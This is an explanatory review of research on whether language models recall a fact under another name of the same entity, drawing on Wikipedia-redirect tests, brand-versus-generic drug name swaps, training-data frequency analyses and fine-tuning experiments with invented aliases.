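# Whether language models carry a learned fact from one name of an entity to another

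## What does it mean for a fact to carry over from one name to another?

Large language models learn from text in which most people, places and products appear under several names. For example, a singer may have a birth name and a stage name, and a newspaper may have a title and an abbreviation. Alias transfer occurs when a model learns a fact under one name and can then give that fact when a question uses another. Researchers study it to find out whether a model attaches what it learns to a person or thing, or only to the words used in the training text.

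Mara Velling, an invented glaciologist in Tromsø, is nicknamed Kestrel. Suppose a model is trained on the sentence "Mara Velling works in Tromsø", and a user later asks, "In which city does Kestrel work?" The model may answer "Tromsø", name another city, or interpret the question as being about a falcon. An entity is the person, place, organisation or thing that a name refers to. An alias is any name of an entity other than the one under which the model learned the fact, so "Kestrel" is the alias here. If the training sentence had used "Kestrel" instead, "Mara Velling" would be the alias, even though it is her canonical name, the standard one that would head her Wikipedia article.

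A model that answers the Kestrel question wrongly may still have memorised the fact. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, distinguish between memorising a fact and being able to recall it from a particular name. In their example, a model that correctly answers a question about the footballer "Pelé" may still fail when the question uses the name "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" instead.

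### How a model takes in a fact

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rare surname such as Velling will probably be split into two or more tokens. The model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, using its weights, which are the numbers (usually billions of them) that training adjusts. The weights are arranged in layers. Each layer works on the output of the previous one, and the last layer produces the prediction.

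In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge collection of text and adjust its weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. Fine-tuning continues this with a far smaller set of texts chosen or written for a purpose. It suits experiments on aliases because an experimenter can write about a person who does not exist, and so be fairly sure that the model did not learn the answer in pretraining. A prompt, the text that a user gives to a finished model, does not change the weights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the consequence as forgetfulness, meaning that whatever the model picked up from one prompt is gone at the next call.

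Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, here (Mara Velling, city of work, Tromsø). A test of alias transfer replaces the subject with another name for the same entity and keeps the relation and object. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built such a test for knowledge editing, a family of methods that insert or replace a single fact in a model. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should name the same sibling when asked about Prince Roger Nelson. The editing benchmark *UniEdit* (2025) defines its alias test the same way.

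The usual score is exact-match accuracy. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the share of questions for which the model's answer matches any of the correct answers. Other tests are looser. Cohen and colleagues, for example, accept an answer if one of the correct names appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. "She works in Tromsø, I believe" would pass their test but fail exact match, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable.

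### Where the link between two names comes from

The sentence "Mara Velling works in Tromsø" doesn't mention Kestrel. To answer the question for the right reason, the model must get the link between Mara Velling and Kestrel from somewhere else.

The model may have learned the link between the names in pretraining, as with well-known aliases such as Pelé's birth name. This is the easiest case for fine-tuning, which only has to add the new fact. The model still has to recognise which entity a name refers to. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) divides this difficulty into variability, where one entity has several names ("Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team), and ambiguity, where one name fits several entities ("Obama" may be Barack or Michelle). Kestrel would pose both problems, since the word mostly refers to a bird. Pretraining text also refers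 to people by a mix of full names, descriptions such as "the 47th president" and pronouns, and an analysis in *LMEnt* (2025) suggests that this mix affects which facts a model learns.

When a model already knows well that two names refer to the same entity, a fact can seem to carry over from one to the other almost automatically. Cohen and colleagues report at least 86.8% accuracy under aliases after an edit, for every model and editing method they tested. However, they counted only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, which probably favours aliases the model already handled well.

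A second possibility is that the fine-tuning data contains a link statement, a sentence such as "Kestrel is Mara Velling". The model must then store both the link and the fact, and use the link to answer a question that does not resemble it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues set up this situation with random strings as aliases. One training document contains a line like "Define xyz Cleopatra", others contain questions and answers about xyz, and the model has to combine them to work out that xyz is Cleopatra. Logically, a link statement is an equality, so whatever is true of one side is true of the other. But a model may not draw that inference from sentences it saw only in training. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, examines whether models do so for equality and other simple relations.

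In other cases, there may be no text stating that the two names belong to the same person, and the model can only infer the link. For example, one document might report that Kestrel led the ice drilling on a certain glacier in May, and another might name Mara Velling as the leader of that expedition. A careful reader with both documents open will connect the names. A model is trained on the documents at different times, among thousands of unrelated texts, and nothing marks them as a pair. It also has to avoid treating two similar glaciologists as the same person.

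Models can make a related kind of inference. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on pairs of inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, such as x + 14, and the model could then write the function as code. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the general finding that a model can work out what a thing is from many data points, even when no single point is enough to identify it. But inferring one hidden function from many examples is a fairly different task from recognising that two names, each appearing in its own passages of the text, refer to the same woman.

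### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

If the prompt contains "Kestrel is Mara Velling" and "Mara Velling works in Tromsø", the model can answer a question about where Kestrel works by reading. If it has seen those sentences only in training, it must recall the link and the fact from its weights, and information recalled this way is called out of context. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates the hard case by asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, with an instruction to answer immediately. The model has to get to 1989, and from there to Camilo José Cela, without writing the year down. The Kestrel question can have the same structure, with a name in place of the year. The model must first recall whom "Kestrel" refers to, then recall where she works. Most papers call this two-step recall "two-hop reasoning".

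A model may be able to combine two facts when they are in its prompt but not when it has learned them in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, gave Llama 3 8B Instruct pairs of invented facts about who a person's spouse was and where that spouse was born. With the facts in the prompt, shuffled among those of ten other couples, the model could sometimes name the spouse's birth city without writing out any steps. When it had learned the two facts by fine-tuning on separate documents, its accuracy stayed at chance, although it correctly answered the single questions about spouses and birth cities. Part of the difficulty is that text passes through the model's layers in one direction, so the model must find the spouse in an earlier layer than the one in which it looks up the city. With both facts in the prompt, it does not have to look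 up either in its weights.

Newer and larger models do better, but the gap remains. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered at least 94% of questions correctly when the prompt supplied chains of up to three facts, hidden among 16 decoy chains. From memory, they answered only 37–64% correctly on chains of two facts, though they had learned each fact. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports similar figures for two 2025 models on facts they had already learned: 60% for Gemini 3 Pro and 31% for Opus 4. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces this shortfall, the "compositionality gap", through several years of earlier work. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) find the same advantage for facts in the prompt across a wider set of inferences.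 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash generally drew more conclusions from a data set in its prompt than from fine-tuning on the same data, although the prompt helped very little on the hardest questions.

These results may not carry over to aliases, because they mostly concern ordinary relations such as marriage or birth year, whereas an alias is another name for the same entity. A model might treat the two names as one thing and need only a single lookup, which would make aliases easier than spouses. Some models also struggle with two-step questions even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) poses what may be the simplest possible two-step question, in seven short sentences with three birth years and three statements that two people share a year. Among models of up to eight billion weights pretrained on a trillion tokens, none reliably beat the guessing rate of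 33.3%. The best reached about 50%, and adding some unrelated text to the prompt removed most of that lead. An experimenter who finds no alias transfer in a small model should therefore check that the model can do the task when all the facts are in the prompt.

It also matters whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. Once it has written "Kestrel is Mara Velling", the link is in its context, and it only has to answer a question about Velling. The fine-tuned models that Balesni and colleagues tested did well when they could write out the intermediate step, but scored at chance without doing so. An accuracy figure for aliases means little unless the experimenter reports whether the model could reason in writing.

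### What a test has to rule out

Suppose a model answers 30% of questions about an entity correctly when they use an alias. To interpret that score, an experimenter needs to know the model's accuracy with the name used in training, its accuracy with an alias that was never linked to that name, and the accuracy expected from guessing. The experimenter also needs to test directly whether the model knows that the alias and the trained name refer to the same entity.

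Accuracy under the trained name limits accuracy under the other name, because a model that cannot correctly answer where Mara Velling works has no fact to carry over to Kestrel. The question should be worded differently from the training sentence, or it tests only whether the model can recite that sentence. Lampinen and colleagues include rephrased training facts for this purpose, and Cohen and colleagues discard every edit that failed. Balesni and colleagues raise accuracy under the trained name by training on each fact in 30 wordings, a form of knowledge augmentation.

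The guessing rate is the score of a model that knows nothing about the person. Sometimes the test's design sets this rate. The test in *Physics of Language Models* uses three people because with two a guess would be right half the time. Lampinen and colleagues measure the rate by running the model before fine-tuning, which also shows whether it had already learned the answers in pretraining. That is more likely when the people are real. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text, since a model could then answer by association and skip the intermediate step.

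Fine-tuning can change how a model guesses. In one test by Lampinen and colleagues, the model had to pick the right name out of four, so blind guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always chose names it had seen as answers in training. This is a good reason to test the same fine-tuned model on some unlinked aliases as well. Half the invented people get a nickname and a statement linking it to them, and the other half get a nickname that no text connects to them. If accuracy on the unlinked nicknames rises above the guessing rate, something other than the link is raising it, such as a nickname that hints at a northern city. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, find that fine-tuned models draw conclusions from merely associated concepts as readily as from causally connected ones, which gives reason to expect such spillover.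 Krasheninnikov and colleagues ran a control of this kind with aliases the model had never seen. Accuracy was above zero because questions about gender or occupation have few plausible answers.

The direct way to check whether a model links two names is to ask it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues ask "What is the name of xyz?", and *Crawling the Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (2023) has the model complete "s is also known as", with a name in place of s. Nishida and colleagues use yes-or-no questions, such as whether NYT is an initialism for The New York Times. Pythia-12B, an open research model, scored 52.2% on these questions, where guessing gives 50%, and it accepted only a third of the true pairs. I would not read a failed check as proof that the link is missing, because a model of this kind may be poor at yes-or-no questions.

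Asking about a fact in several wordings and in both directions helps, because a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

The same 30% can mean very different things depending on these measurements. In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher fine-tunes a model on one fact about each of 1,000 invented people, then asks it about them by nickname. All figures in the table are invented.

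| Invented case | Trained name | Alias with a link | Alias with no link | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 30% | 30% | 5% | 100% |
| Partial transfer | 90% | 30% | 5% | 29% |
| No transfer | 90% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

The last column is the gain from the link divided by the largest possible gain. For partial transfer, that is (30 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 29%.

A model could score 30% under both the trained name and the nickname with full transfer or with none. With full transfer, the model learned few of the facts but can recall those equally well under either name. Equal averages are not enough to show this, because the correct answers could be about different people under each name, so the experimenter should compare the two names person by person. With no transfer, the questions might ask for a profession, and a model that always answers "glaciologist" would score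 30% if three in ten of the invented people are glaciologists, without using any link between the names.

Partial transfer also needs the direct check. Suppose the model correctly identifies the person behind the nickname for only 30% of the people. If it always combined link and fact where it had learned the link, and otherwise did no better than with an unconnected nickname, it would score 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5%, or 30.5%. The observed 30% is then about as high as the learned links allow, and the remedy is to teach the links better. If the model instead identifies 95% of the nicknames, the same calculation gives about 86%, and a score of 30% means that it has usually learned both the link and the fact but fails to combine them.

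## Do trained models give the same answer under different names?

The easiest way to look for alias transfer is to ask a trained model for the same facts about real people and places under two names. This requires no further training, and the names are ones that people really use. But the experimenter does not control the pretraining data, so a correct answer under the second name can have several explanations.

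Nishida and colleagues ran such a test on 13 models. They call their dataset RedirectQA, after the Wikipedia pages that supplied the names.

### How Wikipedia redirects supply the names

A redirect is a Wikipedia page that only forwards readers to another page. For example, "NYT" forwards to "The New York Times". Wikipedia also categorizes many redirects by how the two titles are related, in this case as an initialism. Researchers can therefore collect names in bulk, already sorted by type.

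Some redirects connect two different things, such as a book and its author. Nishida and colleagues therefore hand-picked 33 frequent categories in which both titles name the same entity, and grouped them into three types. Alternative names and abbreviations include birth names (such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder), pseudonyms and initialisms. Spelling variants, such as "Nicolas Sarközy" for "Nicolas Sarkozy", differ from the article title in accents, capitals or punctuation. Typical errors are common mistakes, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo.

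They also dropped any redirect name that matched the English label of another entity. "Kestrel" would fail this filter because it is also the name of a bird. The test therefore leaves out many of the most ambiguous nicknames, and models may do worse on the names people use in ordinary conversation.

The facts come from Wikidata, a public database, and cover 16 relations such as occupation and place of birth. The dataset has 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair are about the same fact, but one uses the canonical name and the other uses a redirect name. Of the redirect names, 8,667 are alternative names or abbreviations, 4,928 are spelling variants and 2,884 are typical errors, and some names count under more than one type. Every question comes in two wordings.

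The experimenters do not know which name a model learned the fact under, so either name in a pair could be the alias in the strict sense. "Redirect name" is therefore a safer term here than "alias".

Ten of the 13 models have public training text: four sizes of Pythia (410 million to 12 billion weights), two of OpenSciRef and four of OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion). The other three are Qwen 3 30B, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt has the form "Q: … A:" and follows 15 solved examples, one from each of the other relations, all with canonical names. The examples show the model that it should answer briefly, and only the first line of its output counts. This leaves the model almost no room to reason in writing, so any link between the names has to come from its weights. An answer is correct if it contains any accepted name of the right entity.

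### Which names change the answer

Before building RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues added redirect names to 4,292 facts from PopQA, an older set of factual questions, and tested Pythia-12B on the resulting 14,489 pairs. The table shows how many pairs fell into each combination.

| | Canonical name: correct | Canonical name: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect name: correct | 4,285 | 608 |
| Redirect name: wrong | 2,821 | 6,775 |

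The outcome changed with the name in 23.7% of pairs. That may sound tolerable, since the model was consistent in the other 76.3%, but in most of the consistent pairs it was wrong both times. A better measure starts from the 7,106 pairs in which it answered correctly under the canonical name. In 60.3% of these it was also correct under the redirect name. In other words, when Pythia-12B could give a fact under the title of the Wikipedia article, it failed to give it under another name about four times in ten. (A fact with several redirect names counts once for each, so entities with many names weigh more heavily in these figures.)

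On RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues report consistency separately for facts that a model got right and facts that it got wrong under the canonical name. Across the models, spelling variants changed the outcome least, alternative names and abbreviations changed it most, and typical errors generally came in between. Among alternative names and abbreviations, initialisms such as NYT were especially difficult, while long forms of a name caused less trouble. Larger models were more consistent in several families, with exceptions, and the three models without public training text also changed their answers under different names. Rewording the questions made little difference to these patterns.

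Pythia-12B gave the same answer under some name changes but not others. It gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". It correctly called David Guetta a DJ, but called him an actor when given his pseudonym, Jack Back. A single wrong letter in the baseball player Stan Coveleski's name also changed the answer to "actor", which seems to be the model's default answer for unfamiliar names.

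The models generally did worse on names that keep less of the canonical name. A long form often keeps the words of the shorter name, while an initialism keeps only first letters. The models did well on spelling variants, but this may be because they process two nearly identical strings in nearly the same way, not because they know that both names belong to one person. Alternative names are therefore the better test of alias transfer, and the models did worst on them.

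Some weak evidence suggests that names matter less. In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) compared translations of factual prompts for Llama-2-7B. Replacing the catalogue style "Tolstoi, Lev Nikolaevich" with the more natural "Lev Nikolaevich Tolstoi" in Russian prompts raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the English title of a book or film instead of a translated one had no consistent effect. But the translations also differed in other ways, and the model only had to rank the right answer above a fixed list of wrong ones. The two forms of Tolstoy's name also contain the same words in a different order, and the RedirectQA results suggest that models can handle such reordering.

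A model sometimes answers correctly under the redirect name but not under the canonical name. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked what sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question used his other name, Pepillo II. Nishida and colleagues conclude that models do not always recall a fact most reliably under the name Wikipedia prefers. This is plausible for a player whom match reports mostly call by his nickname, but the model may also have guessed from the sound of the nickname. In the PopQA trial, the redirect name led to a correct answer in 8.2% of the pairs in which the canonical name had not, a figure that includes lucky guesses.

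A model might fail on a redirect name because it does not know whose name it is. Nishida and colleagues tested this with the yes-or-no questions on which Pythia-12B scored 52.2%. For every true pair of names, they wrote two false ones, one by replacing a random character in a name and the other by substituting a similar but different entity. A model that always answered "no" would be right 66.7% of the time, but Pythia-12B was right only 58.5% of the time. The 52.2% is the average of its accuracy on true pairs and its accuracy on false pairs (71.1%), so a model gains no advantage by always answering "no".

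These scores don't match the results on factual questions. Pythia-12B scored close to chance when asked to confirm spelling variants, although spelling variants barely affected its factual answers. Initialisms and long names got similar scores on the yes-or-no test, although long names worked much better in factual questions. Pythia-12B seems to use some links between names that it cannot confirm when asked.

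### What the frequency of a name explains

Suppose a model's training text mentions the glaciologist 900 times as Mara Velling and 100 times as Kestrel. Her entity frequency is 1,000, the total number of mentions under all her names. The surface frequency of "Kestrel" is 100, the number of mentions of her that use that exact string.

The two numbers help to test two extreme accounts of how a model stores facts. If it stores them separately for each name, its accuracy on questions about Kestrel should depend only on the 100 mentions of Kestrel. If it stores them all under the person and retrieves them equally well from either name, accuracy should depend on the total of 1,000 mentions, however they are divided between the names.

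Nishida and colleagues first counted mentions with DBpedia Spotlight, a program that matches names in text to Wikipedia entities. They ran it on the Pile, which Pythia and OpenSciRef were trained on, and on a random tenth of OLMo 2's training documents. They kept only the names it found at least once. This left 4,284 fact-name pairs for the Pile and 4,356 for OLMo 2, each about a seventh of the dataset.

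Next they correlated accuracy with the logarithm of each frequency. For Pythia-12B, the correlation over all names was 0.218 for entity frequency and 0.183 for surface frequency. These figures don't establish which of the two accounts is correct, because entities that are mentioned often are usually mentioned often under each of their names too.

The third step, partial correlation, deals with this overlap. To isolate the effect of entity frequency, one fits a straight line that predicts accuracy from surface frequency and another that predicts entity frequency from surface frequency. The partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of these two predictions. If it is positive, then among names that are about equally common, the model does better on those whose entity gets more mentions overall. Swapping the roles of the two frequencies gives the partial correlation for surface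 frequency.

| Model | Names in the questions | Entity frequency, controlling for surface frequency | Surface frequency, controlling for entity frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Canonical | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Redirect | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Canonical | 0.127 | −0.010 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Redirect | 0.120 | 0.106 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Canonical | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Redirect | 0.065 | 0.114 |

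All the values in the table are statistically significant except the three negative ones. The entity frequency column is evidence against fully separate storage. If models stored facts separately under each name, mentions of Mara Velling should not help them answer questions about Kestrel. But entity frequency has a positive partial correlation in all ten models with public training text, for both canonical and redirect names.

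Fully shared storage is hard to reconcile with the results for redirect names. For these names, the frequency of the particular name still matters after controlling for entity frequency, and the effect is significant in eight of the ten models. For canonical names, name frequency adds almost nothing beyond entity frequency. Nishida and colleagues settle on an intermediate view, that an entity's names share some of what the model has learned.

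Surface frequency could also affect accuracy in a model that stores all its facts about a person in one place, rather than some under each name. A model that has rarely read "Kestrel" may not have learned whom the name refers to, so it could fail on that name even if it has the facts about her. Correlations with accuracy cannot distinguish a missing fact from a missing link between the name and the person. Evidence from inside a model is better suited to telling them apart. For example, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) finds a single unit for several forms of the name FBI.

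The case against separate storage is also less secure than the consistent signs of the correlations suggest. The correlations are small. A value of 0.146, for example, corresponds to about 2% of the variation that remains after the control. The counting program makes mistakes, and if it misses many mentions of a rare name, the entity count may capture some of the name's own effect. It will also miss most pronouns and descriptions, which the analysis in *LMEnt* suggests affect what a model learns. Articles about famous people often use several of their names close together, so facts about them may appear near their rarer names more often than facts about less famous people do.

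To check whether very rare names were driving the results, Nishida and colleagues repeated the analysis using only redirect names that occur more than ten times. The effect of entity frequency persisted in every model. For Pythia-12B, the partial correlation for surface frequency fell from 0.064 to 0.053 and was no longer significant. For OLMo 2 32B, it was 0.100 and remained significant.

Model size has no clear effect on the balance between surface frequency and entity frequency. In OLMo 2, the partial correlation for surface frequency on redirect names rises from 0.084 in the smallest model to 0.114 in the largest, while the one for entity frequency falls from 0.125 to 0.065. In Pythia, by contrast, entity frequency gains weight with size.

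### Brand names and generic names of drugs

Medicine is a useful second domain because the same drug has a generic name, such as ibuprofen, and often several brand names, such as Advil. In an earlier study, *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced generic names with brand names in two sets of multiple-choice medical questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. They call the modified questions RABBITS.

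The drug names came from RxNorm, a drug vocabulary of the US National Library of Medicine, narrowed down to 525 pairs of one generic and one brand name. A program swapped the names in the questions, and two physicians removed questions in which the new name didn't make sense, for example where a brand sold as a skin cream had replaced a drug given intravenously. This left 378 questions from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA. Because the original questions overwhelmingly use generic names, there were too few swaps from brand to generic to report.

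Accuracy fell by about four percentage points on average, and it fell for 21 of the 23 models. GPT-4o went from 90.4% to 87.4%, Claude 3 Opus from 86.1% to 81.6% and Llama-3-70B from 76.6% to 69.7%. The largest drop was 8.6 points, for Phi-3-medium. Gemini 1 Pro gained 4.1 points, which shows that accuracy on some 700 questions can rise as well as fall by a few points.

These drops are not directly comparable with the results on RedirectQA. A RABBITS question may contain several drug names, in the question or the answer options. It often also gives much other information about the patient, so some questions can probably be answered without knowing what the drug is. A net drop also understates how many outcomes changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the PopQA trial, Pythia-12B's accuracy was 15.3 points lower under redirect names, but the outcome changed for 23.7% of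 the pairs.

For RABBITS, Gallifant and colleagues asked models to match brand and generic drug names in multiple-choice questions. The larger open models and those available through an API scored over 97%, so missing knowledge of which names belong together explains little of their drop. These models seem to have learned both the link and the medical fact but sometimes failed to combine them. However, picking the right name from a short list is easier than recalling it unprompted in the middle of a medical problem.

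Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They searched Dolma, a large public collection of training text, for runs of eight words from the test questions, and found overlaps for 99% of MedQA and 34% of MedMCQA. Accuracy generally fell more on MedMCQA, the set with far less overlap, even though a model that has memorised a question with the generic name might get it wrong when the name changes. They think the heavy overlap explains the smaller drop on MedQA, which would make sense if a model can still recognise a memorised question after one or two words have changed. They also tested OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma, and found no drop on MedQA. But it scored only 31% there, when guessing among four options gives 25%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

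Name frequency is another possible explanation, consistent with RedirectQA. In Dolma, the median generic name in the list occurs 136,682 times and the median brand name 698 times.

Gallifant and colleagues' figures for models with further medical training come closest to showing alias transfer. One fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B scored 85% on the original questions, which used generic names, against 60% for the base model. With brand names it scored 70%, against 53%. Fine-tuning therefore added 25 points with generic names and 17 with brand names, about two thirds as much. A second version gained 20 and 13 points, nearly the same proportion. This would be good evidence of partial transfer if the fine-tuning data had contained only generic names, but it may also have contained brand names or some of the test questions. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that drops in score when brand names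 replace generic ones may help to identify overfitted models.

Later work points to a different cause of the drop. Many generic names end in a syllable that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names with such endings and found that models often described them as if they were real drugs. For example, models described "dimicillin" as an antibiotic for bacterial infections. The ten models tested include GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash.

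They then examined 653 real drugs by replacing the first part of the name, the ending or both with nonsense. To score the ending, they measured how much the probability of the right answer rose when only the real ending was added to a nonsense name, and divided that by the rise from using the complete real name. When OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered multiple-choice questions, the answer came mainly from the ending for 120 drugs and from the combination of both parts for 115. Ai2, which develops the model, reports in its summary *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) that there was little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of drugs.

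If a question replaces "ampicillin" with a brand name, the model loses the clue in the ending "-cillin". Its accuracy may then fall even if it never learned anything about ampicillin in particular, in which case there was no fact to carry over. It is unknown how much of the accuracy drop in RABBITS comes from losing such clues. *When helpfulness backfires* reuses the RABBITS drug names but tests whether models go along with illogical medical requests, so it provides little evidence about recall.

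Searches in October 2026 found no test in which that year's frontier models were asked for the same facts under two names. Studies with newer models, such as that of Mo and colleagues, address other questions. Current models may well do better than those tested in RedirectQA, because larger models were often more consistent there, but this is an extrapolation. Current models can also often reason in writing before answering, which RedirectQA's format practically rules out.

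### What a finished model cannot show

Suppose a university website states that Mara Velling works in Tromsø, and a climbing club's newsletter mentions that Kestrel works there. A model trained on both texts may answer correctly under either name without having connected the two names, because it learned the fact separately under each. The same may be true of any of the 4,285 pairs that Pythia-12B answered correctly under both names, so these matching answers are consistent with alias transfer but do not prove it.

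The frequency analysis does not settle whether a model saw the fact with the redirect name in training, because it counts only how often a name occurs. When a model's training text is public, researchers could search it for passages that contain both the redirect name and the answer, and exclude those facts, much as Yang and colleagues did for two-step questions. The search could still miss passages that word the fact differently. Outside researchers cannot run it for GPT-4o-mini, whose training text is not public.

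Unequal answers are also ambiguous. A model that answers correctly only under the canonical name may lack the link between the names, or may fail to combine the link with the fact. It may also never have known the fact and have guessed correctly from a clue in the canonical name, as with the drug endings. RedirectQA has no control group of unlinked names to show how much guessing contributes.

Testing a finished model reveals only the combined result of all its training. To observe the transfer itself, an experimenter has to choose a fact and the name the model learns it under, then ask about the fact using a name that has never appeared with it.

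## Can a model apply what it already knows to a newly taught alias?

Suppose Mara Velling were so famous that a model had learned in pretraining which city she works in. A developer then fine-tunes the model on one new statement, "Kestrel is Mara Velling". If the model can now name the city where Kestrel works, it must have combined the new statement with the old fact, because no training text mentions Kestrel's workplace.

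In *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can apply what it already knows about an entity to a newly taught alias. They extended the experiment in the 2024 version of the paper, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They found that a fairly small model can apply its knowledge this way to some extent, at least after practice with other aliases. The word order of the statement linking the alias to the entity makes a large difference.

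### Random strings in place of famous names

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a database of notable people to select 4,000 whose Wikipedia pages were among the most read, half of them men and half women. They wrote six questions about each person, on gender, date of birth, date of death, region, occupation and nationality. For most people, they then replaced the name with an alias, a random string of five characters. For example, "When was Cleopatra born?" might become "When was xyz born?" (the paper shortens the aliases to three letters for readability). Unlike a word like "Kestrel", such a string almost certainly meant nothing to the model before fine-tuning.

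The answers are deliberately vague. Dates before 1900 appear only as centuries and dates in the 20th century as decades, because an exact date can identify a person. If the training data gave xyz's birthday as 20 July 356 BC, the model would hardly need a link statement to connect xyz with Alexander the Great. But vague answers are also easier to guess.

A link statement in this experiment consists of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag is a random string that replaces a word such as "define" or "is", so that the model cannot rely on what it learned in pretraining about how definitions work. In the first stage of training, one of the two tags is reliable and always comes with a correct link, meaning that the questions about the alias are about the person named, while the other is unreliable and always comes with a wrong link. For example, an unreliable statement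 might pair abc with Socrates although the answers about abc describe someone else. Nothing in the data explains the tags, so the model can only learn the difference from how well the links fit the answers.

Each link statement and each question is a separate training example. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also avoided packing several examples into one text, so the model's context never contained a link during training on a question about the alias.

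They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages. In the first, the model trained for 20 epochs on data about 70% of the people. In the second, it trained for ten epochs on link statements about another 20%, with no questions. The remaining 10% appeared in neither stage.

| Group | People | What the model trains on | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one: correct link, reliable tag | 1,000 | Link and five questions under the alias | Sixth question |
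| Stage one: wrong link, unreliable tag | 1,000 | Link and five questions under the alias | Sixth question |
| Stage one: no link | 400 | Five questions under the alias | Sixth question |
| Stage one: name not replaced | 400 | Five questions under the real name | Sixth question |
| Stage two: correct link, reliable tag | 400 | Link only | All six questions |
| Stage two: correct link, unreliable tag | 400 | Link only | All six questions |
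| Unseen alias | 400 | Nothing | All six questions |

They repeated the whole procedure 20 times, each time choosing new random aliases and tags and dividing the people into groups again. They rank the groups in the text but give the accuracies only in plots.

### What a link adds when the model has other clues

By the end of the first stage, the model has seen five answers about each alias, and these help it predict the sixth. For example, someone born in the 18th century died in the 18th or 19th, and a French politician probably lived in Europe. Such clues help considerably, since the accuracy of the group without links was not far below that of the group whose names stayed in place.

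A correct link raised accuracy further. The sixth answer is not in the link statement or the five training answers, so the gain presumably comes from what Pythia learned about the person in pretraining. This is some evidence of alias transfer.

Accuracy was slightly lower for aliases with wrong links than for aliases with no link. This is a little surprising, because using a wrong link makes the training questions harder to answer. The most likely explanation is that the model sometimes answered with facts about the wrong person. If so, it was carrying facts across a link here too.

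The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, was practically the same for link statements with either tag. Pythia had therefore memorised both kinds about equally well, yet it made more use of those with the reliable tag. So a model that has been taught an alias may be able to complete "Kestrel is …" perfectly and still make little use of the link when it answers questions.

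Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how accurately the tags marked links as correct or wrong. When both tags came with correct and wrong links equally often, the model favoured links that fitted the training answers, whatever their tag. When the tags were accurate 95% of the time, it favoured wrong links with the reliable tag over correct links with the unreliable one, so the tag had more influence than five training answers about the same alias.

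### When the link is all the model gets

In the second stage, which comes closest to the Kestrel example, the model trains on 800 new aliases that each appear only in a link statement. All 800 links are correct, but half have the reliable tag and half have the unreliable one.

For example, one statement links the alias bgn to Darwin. To answer "When was bgn born?", the model has to recall that bgn is Darwin and that Darwin was born in the 19th century. No fine-tuning example asks about Darwin under any name, so a correct answer must draw on pretraining unless it is a lucky guess.

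Pythia answered more questions correctly about aliases with the reliable tag than about those with the unreliable tag. Only the tag differs between the two groups, so a model that did not use the links would score equally well on both, apart from chance variation.

This gap alone does not quite show that the model used the links correctly. The model might have learned that the unreliable tag means "is not" and avoided the right person's facts for those aliases, while only guessing for the others. The direct question, "What is the name of bgn?", helps to rule this out. The model gave the right name more often when the link had the reliable tag. Accuracy with the unreliable tag cannot be below zero, and a guess among thousands of names is very unlikely to be right, so the model must have recalled at least some people from their aliases. It probably also used some of those links to reach older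 facts, which would explain the gap on the other questions.

This is compatible with the chance-level accuracy that Balesni and colleagues found for spouses' birth cities, because both facts in that experiment were newly taught, whereas here only the link between the names is new.

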